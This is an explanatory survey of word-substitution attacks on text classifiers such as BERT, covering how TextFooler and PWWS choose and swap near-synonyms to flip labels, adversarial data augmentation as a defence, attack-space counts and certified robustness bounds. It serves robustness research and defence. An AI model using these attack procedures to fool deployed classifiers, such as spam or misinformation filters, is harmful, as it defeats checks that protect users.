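# Adversarial data augmentation for text classifiers and its limited coverage of word-substitution attacks

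## Text classifiers, word-substitution attacks and adversarial data augmentation

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one category from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or a topic for a news item. Neural classifiers do this accurately on ordinary text, but an attacker can often change the output by replacing a few words with near-synonyms, even though a reader would give the altered text the same label. This is called a word-substitution attack. The most direct defence is adversarial data augmentation (ADA), in which a developer collects altered texts that the classifier mislabels, attaches the correct labels and adds them to the training data. However, a long text has far more possible alterations than a training set can hold.

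Most experiments on this defence use BERT, a language model from Google, or networks of similar or smaller size. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the network on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and hid most of those, and the network had to predict the originals from the context on both sides. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

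Fine-tuning turns this general network into a classifier, for example one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Every input starts with a special marker token, and the last layer's output at that position, a vector $C$ of 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the whole review. The developer adds one new layer, a matrix $W$ with a row of 768 weights for each label, which makes 1,536 new weights for the two labels. Multiplying $C$ by these weights gives one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$. Training on labelled reviews then adjusts the new weights and all 110 million existing parameters to raise the probability of the correct labels. Devlin and colleagues needed three passes over the data and at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The resulting classifier labelled 93.5% of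 short film-review sentences correctly.

*The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), an overview of the field, still describes the same recipe. Such classifiers remain in use alongside large generative models because they are faster and cheaper. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) estimates that small specialised models respond in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while large generative models take half a second to five seconds. These are a practitioner's rough figures, and they vary with hardware and input length.

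### Attack spaces and robustness

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem formally. A text $x$ is a sequence of words $x_1, \ldots, x_L$. Each position $i$ has a substitution set $S(x,i)$ of allowed words, including the original word. In the paper's example, an attacker may change "best" to "better", "made" to "delivered" and "films" to "movies". The attack space is the set of all texts formed by choosing one allowed word at every position. If three positions in a sentence have 2, 3 and 4 allowed words and the rest are fixed, the attack space contains 24 texts, including the original.

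Some researchers also limit how many words an attacker may change in a text. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, give 10% or 20% of the text's length as common limits, so an attacker could change at most two or four words of a 20-word sentence.

An adversarial example is a member of the attack space that the classifier labels wrongly although the correct label has not changed. A classifier is robust at an input if it labels every member of that input's attack space correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which it is robust. Suppose a classifier labels 92 of 100 reviews correctly, and 70 of those 92 have at least one adversarial example. Its clean accuracy is 92% and its robust accuracy is 22%. Nobody can check every member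 of a large attack space, so experimenters usually run an attack and measure accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. This is never lower than robust accuracy, and it is higher if the attack fails to find an adversarial example for an input that has one.

Five datasets recur in this literature. *Is BERT Really Robust?* by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) is the source of any average lengths given below.

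| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence about a film is positive or negative | One sentence (20 words on average in MR, a similar collection) |
| IMDB | Whether a whole film review is positive or negative | 215 words |
| AG News | Whether a news item belongs to World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology | 43 words |
| BoolQ | The yes-or-no answer to a question about a Wikipedia paragraph | One paragraph plus a question |
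| SNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither | 8 words |

Word counts vary between papers. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) give 326 words for IMDB and 279 for AG News in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. The AG News figure seems far too high for a headline and a short description, and looks more like a character count.

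On SNLI and BoolQ, the attacker can usually change only part of the input. Jia and colleagues allow changes only to the second sentence of an SNLI pair. Ivgi and Berant allow changes only to the BoolQ paragraph, and they exclude any noun, verb or adjective that also appears in the question, because replacing it could change the answer.

### The parts of an attack

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, break an attack into a transformation that generates replacements, constraints that reject bad ones, and a search that selects which combinations to try. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library for running such attacks, also lists a goal function, which tests whether the attack succeeded. Here, an attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label.

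Many word-substitution attacks use word embeddings, the vectors by which a model represents words, and treat a word's nearest neighbours as its synonyms. These embeddings are usually "counter-fitted", which places antonyms far apart. Other attacks take synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, or use a masked language model like BERT to predict a replacement from the surrounding text. Yoo and Qi point out that embeddings tend to produce real synonyms that may not fit the sentence, while a masked language model tends to produce words that fit but may mean something else.

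*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists four kinds of constraints on adversarial text, following Morris and colleagues. Semantic constraints require that the meaning stay the same, and grammatical constraints require that the changes introduce no new errors. Overlap constraints limit how much the altered text may differ from the original at the character level. Non-suspicion constraints require that the text not look altered, which depends on the setting. For example, a Shakespearean synonym in a modern academic paper may be correct but still reveal the attack. Software can check part of speech or estimate similarity of meaning, but these checks only approximate what a human reader would accept.

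The search matters because the attack space grows exponentially with the length of the text, and each candidate costs a query to the classifier.

### TextFooler and PWWS

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, is probably the easiest way to see how the parts work together. It is a "black-box" attack, meaning the attacker sees the classifier's labels and confidence scores but not its parameters. It works as follows on a film review.

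1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion alone flips the label, it adds the rise in the probability of the new label. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list.
2. Propose substitutes. For the most important word, it takes up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (a value of 1 means that two vectors point the same way).
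3. Check the constraints. It keeps the candidates that have the same part of speech as the original. It puts each of these into the sentence and compares sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that maps a sentence to a vector. Candidates below a similarity threshold drop out.
4. Query the classifier. If any remaining candidate flips the label, TextFooler chooses the one that stays closest to the original sentence, and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and returns to step 2 with the next word.

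The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the label changes. Step 3 is slightly ambiguous because the paper's text describes comparing the new sentence with the original, while the pseudocode compares it with the sentence as altered so far. The second comparison would let small changes in meaning add up.

In one published example, a film review says the characters are "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier, a recurrent network, changed the review's label. BERT was little more robust. TextFooler cut its accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using 1,134 queries per review on average. On AG News, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, though TextFooler had to change 22.0% of the words.

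Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, while changing the same share of words, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% rather than 11.5%. So BERT tolerates many synonym swaps, even several at once, but fails on particular ones that an attacker has to search for.

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, is the attack of Ren and colleagues. It takes substitutes from WordNet, and it may also swap a named entity, such as a person or a place, for another of the same type. For each word it first finds the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and calls the size of that fall $\Delta P_i$. It then measures the word's saliency $S_i$, which is the fall when an "unknown" token takes the word's place. The score

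$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

fixes the order of replacement, and PWWS works down the list until the label flips. It thus chooses every substitute against the unaltered text before it changes anything, while TextFooler ranks words by deletion alone and picks each substitute in light of the changes already made. PWWS also lacks the sentence-similarity check. The version in the TextAttack library imports only two constraints, one that protects stop words and one against changing the same word twice.

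Ren and colleagues sometimes flipped a classifier's prediction by changing one word. In a positive IMDB review they changed "funny" to "laughable", which is hardly a neutral swap. In a negative review they replaced a number in the writer's score of 1/10 with a 7. The correct label for that review is still negative, since the rest of it tells people not to watch the film, but the altered score no longer means the same thing.

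Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran both attacks on BERT in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. On SST-2, the model's accuracy fell from 91.27% on clean text to 14.83% under PWWS and 2.97% under TextFooler.

Some of these successes may not be genuine adversarial examples, because changing words can also change the correct label. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 original and altered MR sentences and found 92% agreement between the two versions; on SNLI it was 85%. Agreement was fairly high, but the correct label may still have changed in up to 15 of every 100 pairs. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), judges rated how well TextFooler's changes preserved meaning at an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the paper's proposed threshold of 4. Ivgi and Berant found a case in which TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing", which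 reverses the sentiment, and they used a stricter filter in their own experiments. The accuracy figures above therefore probably make BERT look somewhat worse than it is. If a defence reuses these texts as training data, a sentence with reversed sentiment would enter the training set with the wrong label.

### Training on adversarial examples

ADA applies the attack to the developer's own training data. In the notation of Si and colleagues, the developer starts from a labelled set $D_{ori}$ and fine-tunes a model on it, the victim model $f_v$. An attack such as TextFooler then goes through the training inputs and looks, for each text $x_i$ with label $y_i$, for an altered text $x_i'$ on which the victim's output changes. Each success goes into a new set $D_{adv}$ with the original label $y_i$. Finally the developer trains on the union of the two:

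$$D_{ADA} = D_{ori} \cup D_{adv}.$$

Suppose the victim model misclassifies a positive review as negative once "funny" is replaced with "laughable". The augmented training set would then contain both versions, each labeled positive. This is meant to teach the new model to label altered texts correctly, including ones outside the training set. The basic form of augmentation runs the attack once, against a fixed model, while the online variant runs it during training against the current model.

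Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort defences into adversarial training, methods that detect or control the alterations, and methods that certify robustness mathematically. ADA belongs to the first group, and some papers call it adversarial training. ADA is practical because developers do not have to redesign the classifier and can use the same procedure with any attack that produces altered texts.

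The gains in early tests were modest. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's examples and then attacked the new model. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Si and colleagues reported increases from 2.97% to 9.01% on SST-2 and from 1.64% to 3.07% on IMDB. After retraining, TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words in an MR sentence, up from 16.7%, but the attack still succeeded on most inputs.

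Si and colleagues name two weaknesses of ADA: lower clean accuracy and too few examples. They attribute the lower accuracy to the difference between adversarial and ordinary texts, which makes the model fit less well to the data it will mostly classify. The evidence that ADA lowers clean accuracy is mixed. In their own SST-2 runs with BERT, clean accuracy fell from 91.27% to 90.12% with PWWS examples. On IMDB it fell from 97.75% to 96.93%, a difference of four reviews in their test set of 488. They cite Ren and colleagues in support, but that paper reports that a convolutional network became more accurate on unaltered IMDB reviews after PWWS examples were added to its training set. Yoo and Qi found that the effect can depend on the substitutes. Training with embedding-based synonyms could raise clean accuracy, while training with words from a masked language model tended to lower it. ADA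 may therefore reduce clean accuracy slightly, but the loss does not look inherent to the method.

The shortage of examples is harder to avoid. The procedure yields at most one adversarial text per training input and attack, and generating it is slow. Yoo and Qi found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 17 seconds a review. At that rate, producing one altered copy of each of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take five days, and each copy would be only one text in its review's attack space.

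## How many sentences an attack can reach

The choice of word at one position of a text does not restrict the choices elsewhere, so the options multiply. For a text $x$ of $L$ words, the attack space contains

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} |S(x,i)| = |S(x,1)| \times |S(x,2)| \times \cdots \times |S(x,L)|$$

texts, where $|S(x,i)|$ is the number of words in the substitution set at position $i$. A position that allows no change contributes a factor of one.

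The count is simpler if each of a text's $N$ replaceable words has the same number of substitutes, $M$. The attacker can keep each word or swap in one of its substitutes, which gives $M+1$ options per word and $(M+1)^N$ texts. One of these is the original, so there are $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered texts. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, use this formula to explain why attacks search selectively instead of trying every text, and Yoo and Qi repeat it.

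If each replaceable word can be left unchanged or swapped for one of four substitutes, every additional replaceable word multiplies the number of texts an attack can reach by five. Five replaceable words give 3,125 texts. Doubling the number of replaceable words squares the number of texts, so ten give about 9.8 million and twenty give about 95 trillion.

### Limiting the number of changes

If an attacker may change at most $r$ words, the count needs one more step. Take the texts with exactly $k$ changed words. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose which words change, and each of them can take any of $M$ substitutes, which gives $M^k$ combinations. Adding up the cases from no changes to $r$ changes gives

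$$\sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{N}{k} M^k.$$

For five replaceable words with four substitutes each, the terms are as follows.

| Words changed | Choices of positions | Choices of substitutes | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 640 |
| 4 | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The column adds up to 3,125, but the first three rows add up to only 181, so a limit of two changes removes 94% of the possible texts. Most of the 3,125 texts are heavily altered. On average, they have four of their five replaceable words changed.

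For long texts, a fixed limit on word changes restricts the attacker more than a percentage limit does. If the attacker may change two words, the number of reachable sentences grows roughly with the square of $N$. A limit of 10% of the words allows more changes as the text gets longer, so the number of reachable sentences still grows exponentially, though more slowly than with no limit.

### Measured sizes

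Jia and colleagues report a median of $10^{31}$ possible texts for an IMDB review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. Their rules allow up to eight substitutes per word and set no limit on the number of changed words.

Ivgi and Berant estimate how many sentences an attack can reach for three datasets. The last column of the table below applies their limit of 10% changed words, which their published estimates leave out. Its values are calculated from the averages in the table and are not published measurements.

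| Dataset | Words per text | Replaceable words | Substitutes per replaceable word | Published estimate | With the 10% limit (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 27.7 | about 7 |
| BoolQ | 97.7 | 38.7 | 3.6 | $3.64 \times 10^{25}$ | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| IMDB | 242.4 | 97.3 | 3.6 | $2.27 \times 10^{64}$ | about $9 \times 10^{36}$ |

The published estimates match $(M+1)^N$ at the average values of $M$ and $N$. For IMDB, $4.6^{97.3}$ is about $3 \times 10^{64}$, and the rounding of the averages accounts for the difference from the published figure. The limit lets an attacker change at most 25 words of an average IMDB review. With $N = 97$, $M = 3.6$ and $r = 25$, the sum above gives roughly $10^{37}$ texts. This is smaller than the published figure by a factor of more than $10^{27}$, but still too many to check exhaustively. A computer that classified a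 billion reviews per second would need about $3 \times 10^{20}$ years.

These estimates are for a text with average properties, not the average size of an attack space. Because size grows exponentially with length, a few long texts have far larger spaces than the rest. The SST-2 figure is also based on very short texts. A 20-word sentence with the same proportion of replaceable words would have six, giving an attack space of about 1,500 texts, or about 100 if the attacker could change only two words.

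A program can easily run the classifier on all 1,500 versions of a sentence and determine whether any of them changes the label. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) describes such an exhaustive check for typing errors. In its example, an attacker can replace up to three letters in the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with a nearby key on the keyboard, which makes 2,951 altered versions. The sentence has 26 letters, and the formula gives exactly this number if each letter has one possible replacement: 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three. With no limit on typos, there would be about 67 million.

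### Why the sizes differ

Text length has the largest effect on the number of sentences an attack can reach. In Ivgi and Berant's table, BoolQ paragraphs and IMDB reviews have the same average number of substitutes per replaceable word, and about 40% of the words are replaceable in both. The reviews are longer and have about two and a half times as many replaceable words, which raises the estimate from $10^{25}$ for BoolQ to $10^{64}$ for IMDB.

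An attack's success rate also depends on its source of synonyms. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp customer reviews, using the same greedy search with three sources of substitutes. The attack succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with counter-fitted embeddings (810 queries per review), 63.2% with WordNet (1,480 queries), and 93.2% with HowNet (3,668 queries), a database that describes words by their units of meaning. The search tries every available substitute at each step, so the query counts give a rough idea of how many substitutes were available. The filters also differed somewhat, so the synonym source may not explain the whole gap in success rates.

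Filters remove substitutes that do not suit the sentence. "Similar" may be a synonym of "like", but it cannot replace the verb in "I like this film". Ivgi and Berant reject a substitute if it changes the part of speech or raises the perplexity of the text by more than 25%. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is under a language model, here GPT-2. Ivgi and Berant also require the text around the substitution to keep a similar meaning, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. Jia and colleagues also use a language model, and reject a substitute that makes the surrounding passage much less probable.

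In both papers the filter tests each substitution with the rest of the original text unchanged. The permitted words at one position therefore never depend on changes at another, which makes the space easy to define and count. However, two substitutions that each pass the test may not fit together. In one of Jia and colleagues' published examples, an attack changed "I thought it was incredible how the did it" (the typo is the reviewer's) to "I figured it was unthinkable how the am it".

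Under earlier rules, an attacker could replace a word, then replace the replacement, and move a little further from the original meaning each time. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) allowed this because it looked up substitutes for the text as altered so far. Jia and colleagues took their synonym lists from that paper and measured how far such chains could lead. They linked every word in a vocabulary of 50,000 to its permitted substitutes, then to the substitutes of those words, and so on. This joined 19,122 words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", while another 24,389 words had no substitutes. To prevent such chains, Jia and colleagues define substitutes by the original text only and let an attacker replace each word once.

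Ivgi and Berant's figure of $10^{64}$ for IMDB is far larger than Jia and colleagues' median of $10^{31}$, although both use the same synonym lists. Part of the gap arises because Ivgi and Berant calculate their figure for a review of average length, and a minority of very long reviews raises that average. The language-model filters probably account for much of the rest, though neither paper breaks the difference down.

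### How much of the space is valid

All these counts assume that every substitution preserves the correct label. Replacing "compelling" with "unconvincing" in an SST-2 sentence clearly violates this assumption, and Ivgi and Berant found other violations in TextFooler's attack space. In one, an "unwise" mixture of two films became a "sensible" one, which turned criticism into praise. In another, for a BoolQ question about whether 1 is a prime factor of every number, TextFooler replaced "prime" in the paragraph with "incipient" and a misspelling of "first", so the paragraph no longer provided a basis for an answer. The labels of IMDB reviews mostly remained correct, although many passages became hard to understand. A long review usually expresses its verdict several times, so one bad substitution is less likely to reverse it.

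Ivgi and Berant tested their own, stricter space of word substitutions with 25 graduate students in natural language processing. They took 100 texts each from SST-2 and BoolQ and 50 from IMDB, and made two altered versions of each, one by random sampling and one with a search attack. Two students labelled each version, and no student saw more than one version of the same text. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

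| Dataset | Original | Random substitutions | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 |

Random members of the space were about as easy to label as the originals, which supports the claim that the space mostly preserves labels. The attacked texts were slightly harder to label on all three datasets, though the IMDB difference is only about two judgements in a hundred. It makes sense that attacked texts would be harder, because a search attack looks for texts that lower the classifier's confidence in the original label, and a text whose correct label has changed is likely to do that. Invalid texts should therefore be more common among an attack's successes, which a developer adds to the training data in ADA, than in the space as a whole.

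Preserving the label is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning, and attacks do much worse at preserving meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, TextFooler changed a film's description from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts. Judges gave the 2018 genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them, an average of 2.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning. But the human study in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* had found that the same attack's texts resembled the originals. The wording of the question may explain the disagreement, since people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

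*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* also tested TextFooler under stricter rules. It used human ratings to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new sentence, and it added the grammar checker as a filter. Judges' average rating for IMDB rose from 3.41 to 4.06, so on average they agreed that the meaning was the same. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR. The stricter attack also produced fewer training examples, with 825 adversarial texts from 9,595 MR training sentences, compared with 7,382 for the original.

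The evidence suggests that the low success rate came from the smaller search space rather than a weak search. Under the same strict rules on MR, the genetic algorithm made over 160 times as many queries and raised the success rate only to 12.0%. Thresholds this high must also reject many good synonyms, so the low rate does not show that nearly all of TextFooler's earlier successes were invalid.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the lists of substitutes. WordNet groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. "Urge" is a synonym in a different sense, but PWWS treats both as possible substitutes. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS had made in AG News items. About 20% matched the original word's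 sense, and 75% belonged to another sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, which usually produced a grammatical error.

Embeddings and masked language models did worse. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed and compared them with WordNet. For each word, the counter-fitted embeddings produced an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. BERT's predictions for a hidden word included an average of 0.08 and 0.36, respectively, and occasionally an antonym.

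The usual filters catch only some of the bad candidates. Cosine similarity between words separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.627 at separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, on Chiang and Lee's scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave similar scores to sentences with antonyms and sentences with synonyms when comparing them to the original. Replacing up to ten words with random common words still left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.

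The count depends heavily on which substitutes are allowed. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News item. With 30 candidates for each word, plus the original word, there are $31^9$ combinations, or about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$. If only WordNet synonyms are allowed, in any sense of the word, the average of 1.23 per word gives about 1,400 combinations. Allowing only synonyms in the right sense gives about 6. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates because they treat every word as average and ignore the attack's filters.

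Chiang and Lee's standard is probably too strict for judging labels, however. They had no human ratings of the candidates outside WordNet's lists, and some of those candidates may be acceptable in context. They also used software to identify each original word's sense, and its mistakes would affect the figures. A substitution can also change a news item's meaning without changing its topic. If "urge" replaces "recommend" in a sports report, the report still belongs under Sports, so a classifier that moves it to Business has made an error.

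Other human evaluations give very different results. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and found that their texts were often unnatural and did not properly preserve the label. In *LimeAttack* (2023), people labelled 81.2% of original MR sentences correctly and 76.7% of attacked sentences, a fairly small drop. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found that a trained paraphrasing model kept the label in 59% of cases, and the strongest competing attack in 50%. That paper warns against comparing such rates between papers, because they depend on the instructions, the strictness of the judges and the dataset.

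Recent competition entries did particularly badly on meaning. Judges found that only 11% of the altered texts in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) kept their meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsensical. The second attack also deletes words, and nearly all the texts judged came from attacks on an adversarially trained model, so 7% is not a fair estimate for ordinary synonym substitution. Better substitutes are possible. The attack in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) produced texts whose labels agreed with human judgement more often than those from TextFooler or from BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT.

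The largest published sizes therefore overstate the number of valid attacks, probably by many orders of magnitude. For short texts, removing the invalid substitutes may leave only a few alternatives. Long texts can still have many, because the choices at each word multiply. If only one in five of the 97 replaceable words in an average IMDB review had a valid substitute, and each of those words had just one, the review would still have $2^{19}$, or 524,288, valid versions.

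## Measuring robustness when the attack space cannot be enumerated

Researchers cannot check every altered version of a long text, so they have to measure robustness indirectly. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang et al., 2022) distinguishes four questions about an input and its attack space.

| Question | Kind of problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does an adversarial example exist? | Search | In NP |
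| What is the smallest change that yields one? | Optimisation | NP-hard |
| Can one prove that there are none? | Proof | In coNP |
| How many are there? | Counting | #P-hard |

A problem belongs to NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes a long time. Finding an adversarial example is such a problem, because one run of the classifier shows whether a text gets the wrong label. The claim that no adversarial examples exist belongs to coNP, the class of claims that a counterexample can quickly refute. Nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm that claim in general. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as everything in NP, and all known algorithms for them can take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the input size. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. Counting adversarial examples is at least as hard as finding out whether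 any exist, because the count shows whether it is zero. The #P-hardness result comes from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019).

These classes describe the worst case over all networks and tasks, so quick answers may still be possible for short sentences or small changes, and approximate answers for long texts.

### Upper and lower bounds

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

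Proofs, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. When a proof succeeds for an input, the classifier labels every text in that input's attack space correctly. But the proof methods fast enough for long texts rely on approximations, so they can fail even on inputs where the classifier is robust. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

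Jia and colleagues measured both bounds for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. For the upper bound, they ran a genetic attack for 40 rounds with a population of 60 altered texts. For the lower bound, they used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that each number inside the network must stay within under any allowed substitutions.

| Training | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
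|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| With four random altered copies of each review | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| Designed to make the proof succeed | 74.2 | 75.0 |

The last network's robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, a range narrow enough for practical purposes. For the network trained on altered copies, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Augmentation clearly made the genetic attack less successful, but the table doesn't show how many of the reviews that withstood it would also withstand a better attack. The certified figure of 0.3% is only weak evidence against augmentation, because interval bounds tend to be loose for networks that weren't trained to tighten them.

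On short texts, researchers can compare an attack's upper bound on robust accuracy with the true value. Huang and colleagues attacked small convolutional networks with HotFlip, which uses the network's gradients to pick promising replacements, and then checked every permitted text. For adversarial training, they ran HotFlip against the current network as it trained.

| Permitted changes | Training | Accuracy under HotFlip (%) | True robust accuracy (%) |
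|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 synonyms, film-review sentences | Ordinary | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | Adversarial | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Up to 3 typos, film-review sentences | Ordinary | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | Adversarial | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Up to 2 typos, AG News | Ordinary | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| | Adversarial | 85.5 | 81.6 |

For synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, HotFlip's estimate of robustness was within about two percentage points of the true value. For typos in the same sentences, where the largest attack space held 1,436,026 texts, HotFlip missed many successful attacks. It showed adversarial training adding 38 points of robustness to typos, but the true gain was about 15. On AG News, the true gain was 16.5 points and HotFlip showed only 10.1, so training against an attack does not always make that attack a less accurate test of the model. Readers therefore cannot apply a standard correction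 to accuracy under attack.

Even in the small synonym space, HotFlip missed some simple errors. For example, the exhaustive check found that changing "loudly" to "aloud" in the film review phrase "fails loudly in execution" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

### The smallest change that causes an error

Yang and colleagues define the maximum robustness radius of an input as the largest number of words for which no combination of changes alters the classifier's prediction. An adversarial example with five changed words proves that the radius is at most four. A proof that no change of up to three words alters the prediction shows that the radius is at least three.

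To get a low upper bound, an attack has to change as few words as possible. Yang and colleagues built one that works through a text position by position:

1. Keep the $K$ altered texts to which the classifier gives the lowest probability of the correct label.
2. Among the positions not yet tried, choose the one where a substitution looks likely to lower that probability most. The attack estimates this on a sample of the kept texts.
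3. Put every allowed word at that position in all $K$ texts, and stop if one of the results is an adversarial example within the limit on changes.

Keeping every text instead of only $K$ would guarantee the best result, but the number of texts would then grow exponentially.

Yang and colleagues' better search found many more successful attacks than TextFooler's, although both used the same substitutes and could change up to 25% of the words. On 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, TextFooler succeeded on 71.4% and the new attack on 89.9%, changing 4.52 words on average. On MR, the success rates were 33.8% and 65.0%. A researcher with only TextFooler would have reported that BERT withstood attacks on 66% of these MR sentences, when the true figure was at most 35%.

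For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues simply test every text with up to $r$ changed words. This is feasible because the number of such texts grows only polynomially with the length of the text if $r$ stays fixed. Suppose a text has $N$ replaceable words with $M$ substitutes each. Choose any $r$ positions and put any allowed word, including the original, at each of them. This produces every text with at most $r$ changes, some of them more than once, so their number is at most

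$$\binom{N}{r}(M+1)^r \le \bigl(N(M+1)\bigr)^r.$$

With $r = 3$, doubling the number of replaceable words multiplies the final bound by eight but squares the size of the full attack space.

Even a polynomial number of versions can be large. Yang and colleagues allowed up to five substitutes per word. At that limit, a review with 97 replaceable words, the average that Ivgi and Berant found for IMDB, would have 485 versions with one change, 116,400 with two, 18.4 million with three and 2.2 billion with four. In the results for BERT, the computation required rises quickly.

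| Changed words allowed | IMDB: withstand all (%) | MR: withstand all (%) | SNLI: withstand all (%) | Seconds per certified IMDB review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.34 | 80.00 | 28.57 | 3 |
| 2 | 74.09 | 60.00 | 11.99 | 247 |
| 3 | 61.52 | 43.50 | 7.63 | 6,448 |
| 4 | not reported | 32.50 | 6.42 | not reported |

A proof for three changes took an average of one hour and 47 minutes per review. When an adversarial example existed, the program found it in about eight seconds on average. It tests the most sensitive words first and can stop at the first error, while a proof has to cover every text. Yang and colleagues report testing 200 inputs, although the IMDB and SNLI percentages are not exact shares of 200. With about 200 inputs, the 61.52% figure has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points.

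The IMDB results are better than the attack success rate might suggest. If the two samples are comparable, about half of all reviews withstand every change of up to three words but still have an adversarial example with more changes. BERT does much worse on SNLI, perhaps because the attacked sentences average only eight words, so each word matters more to the label. The recurrent network in the same study did better than BERT on SNLI, withstanding every one-word change on 43.10% of inputs, but worse on IMDB and MR.

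Enumeration does not help at the substitution limits that most attacks use. A limit of a quarter of the words allows 53 substitutions in an average 215-word review, and the polynomial bound is no longer useful when $r$ is that large.

Another approach is to measure the distance from an input to the nearest point in embedding space at which the classifier's output changes. Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, so La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) calculate bounds for it in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. A tree search over plausible substitutions gives an upper bound, and linear approximations of the network's layers give a lower bound.

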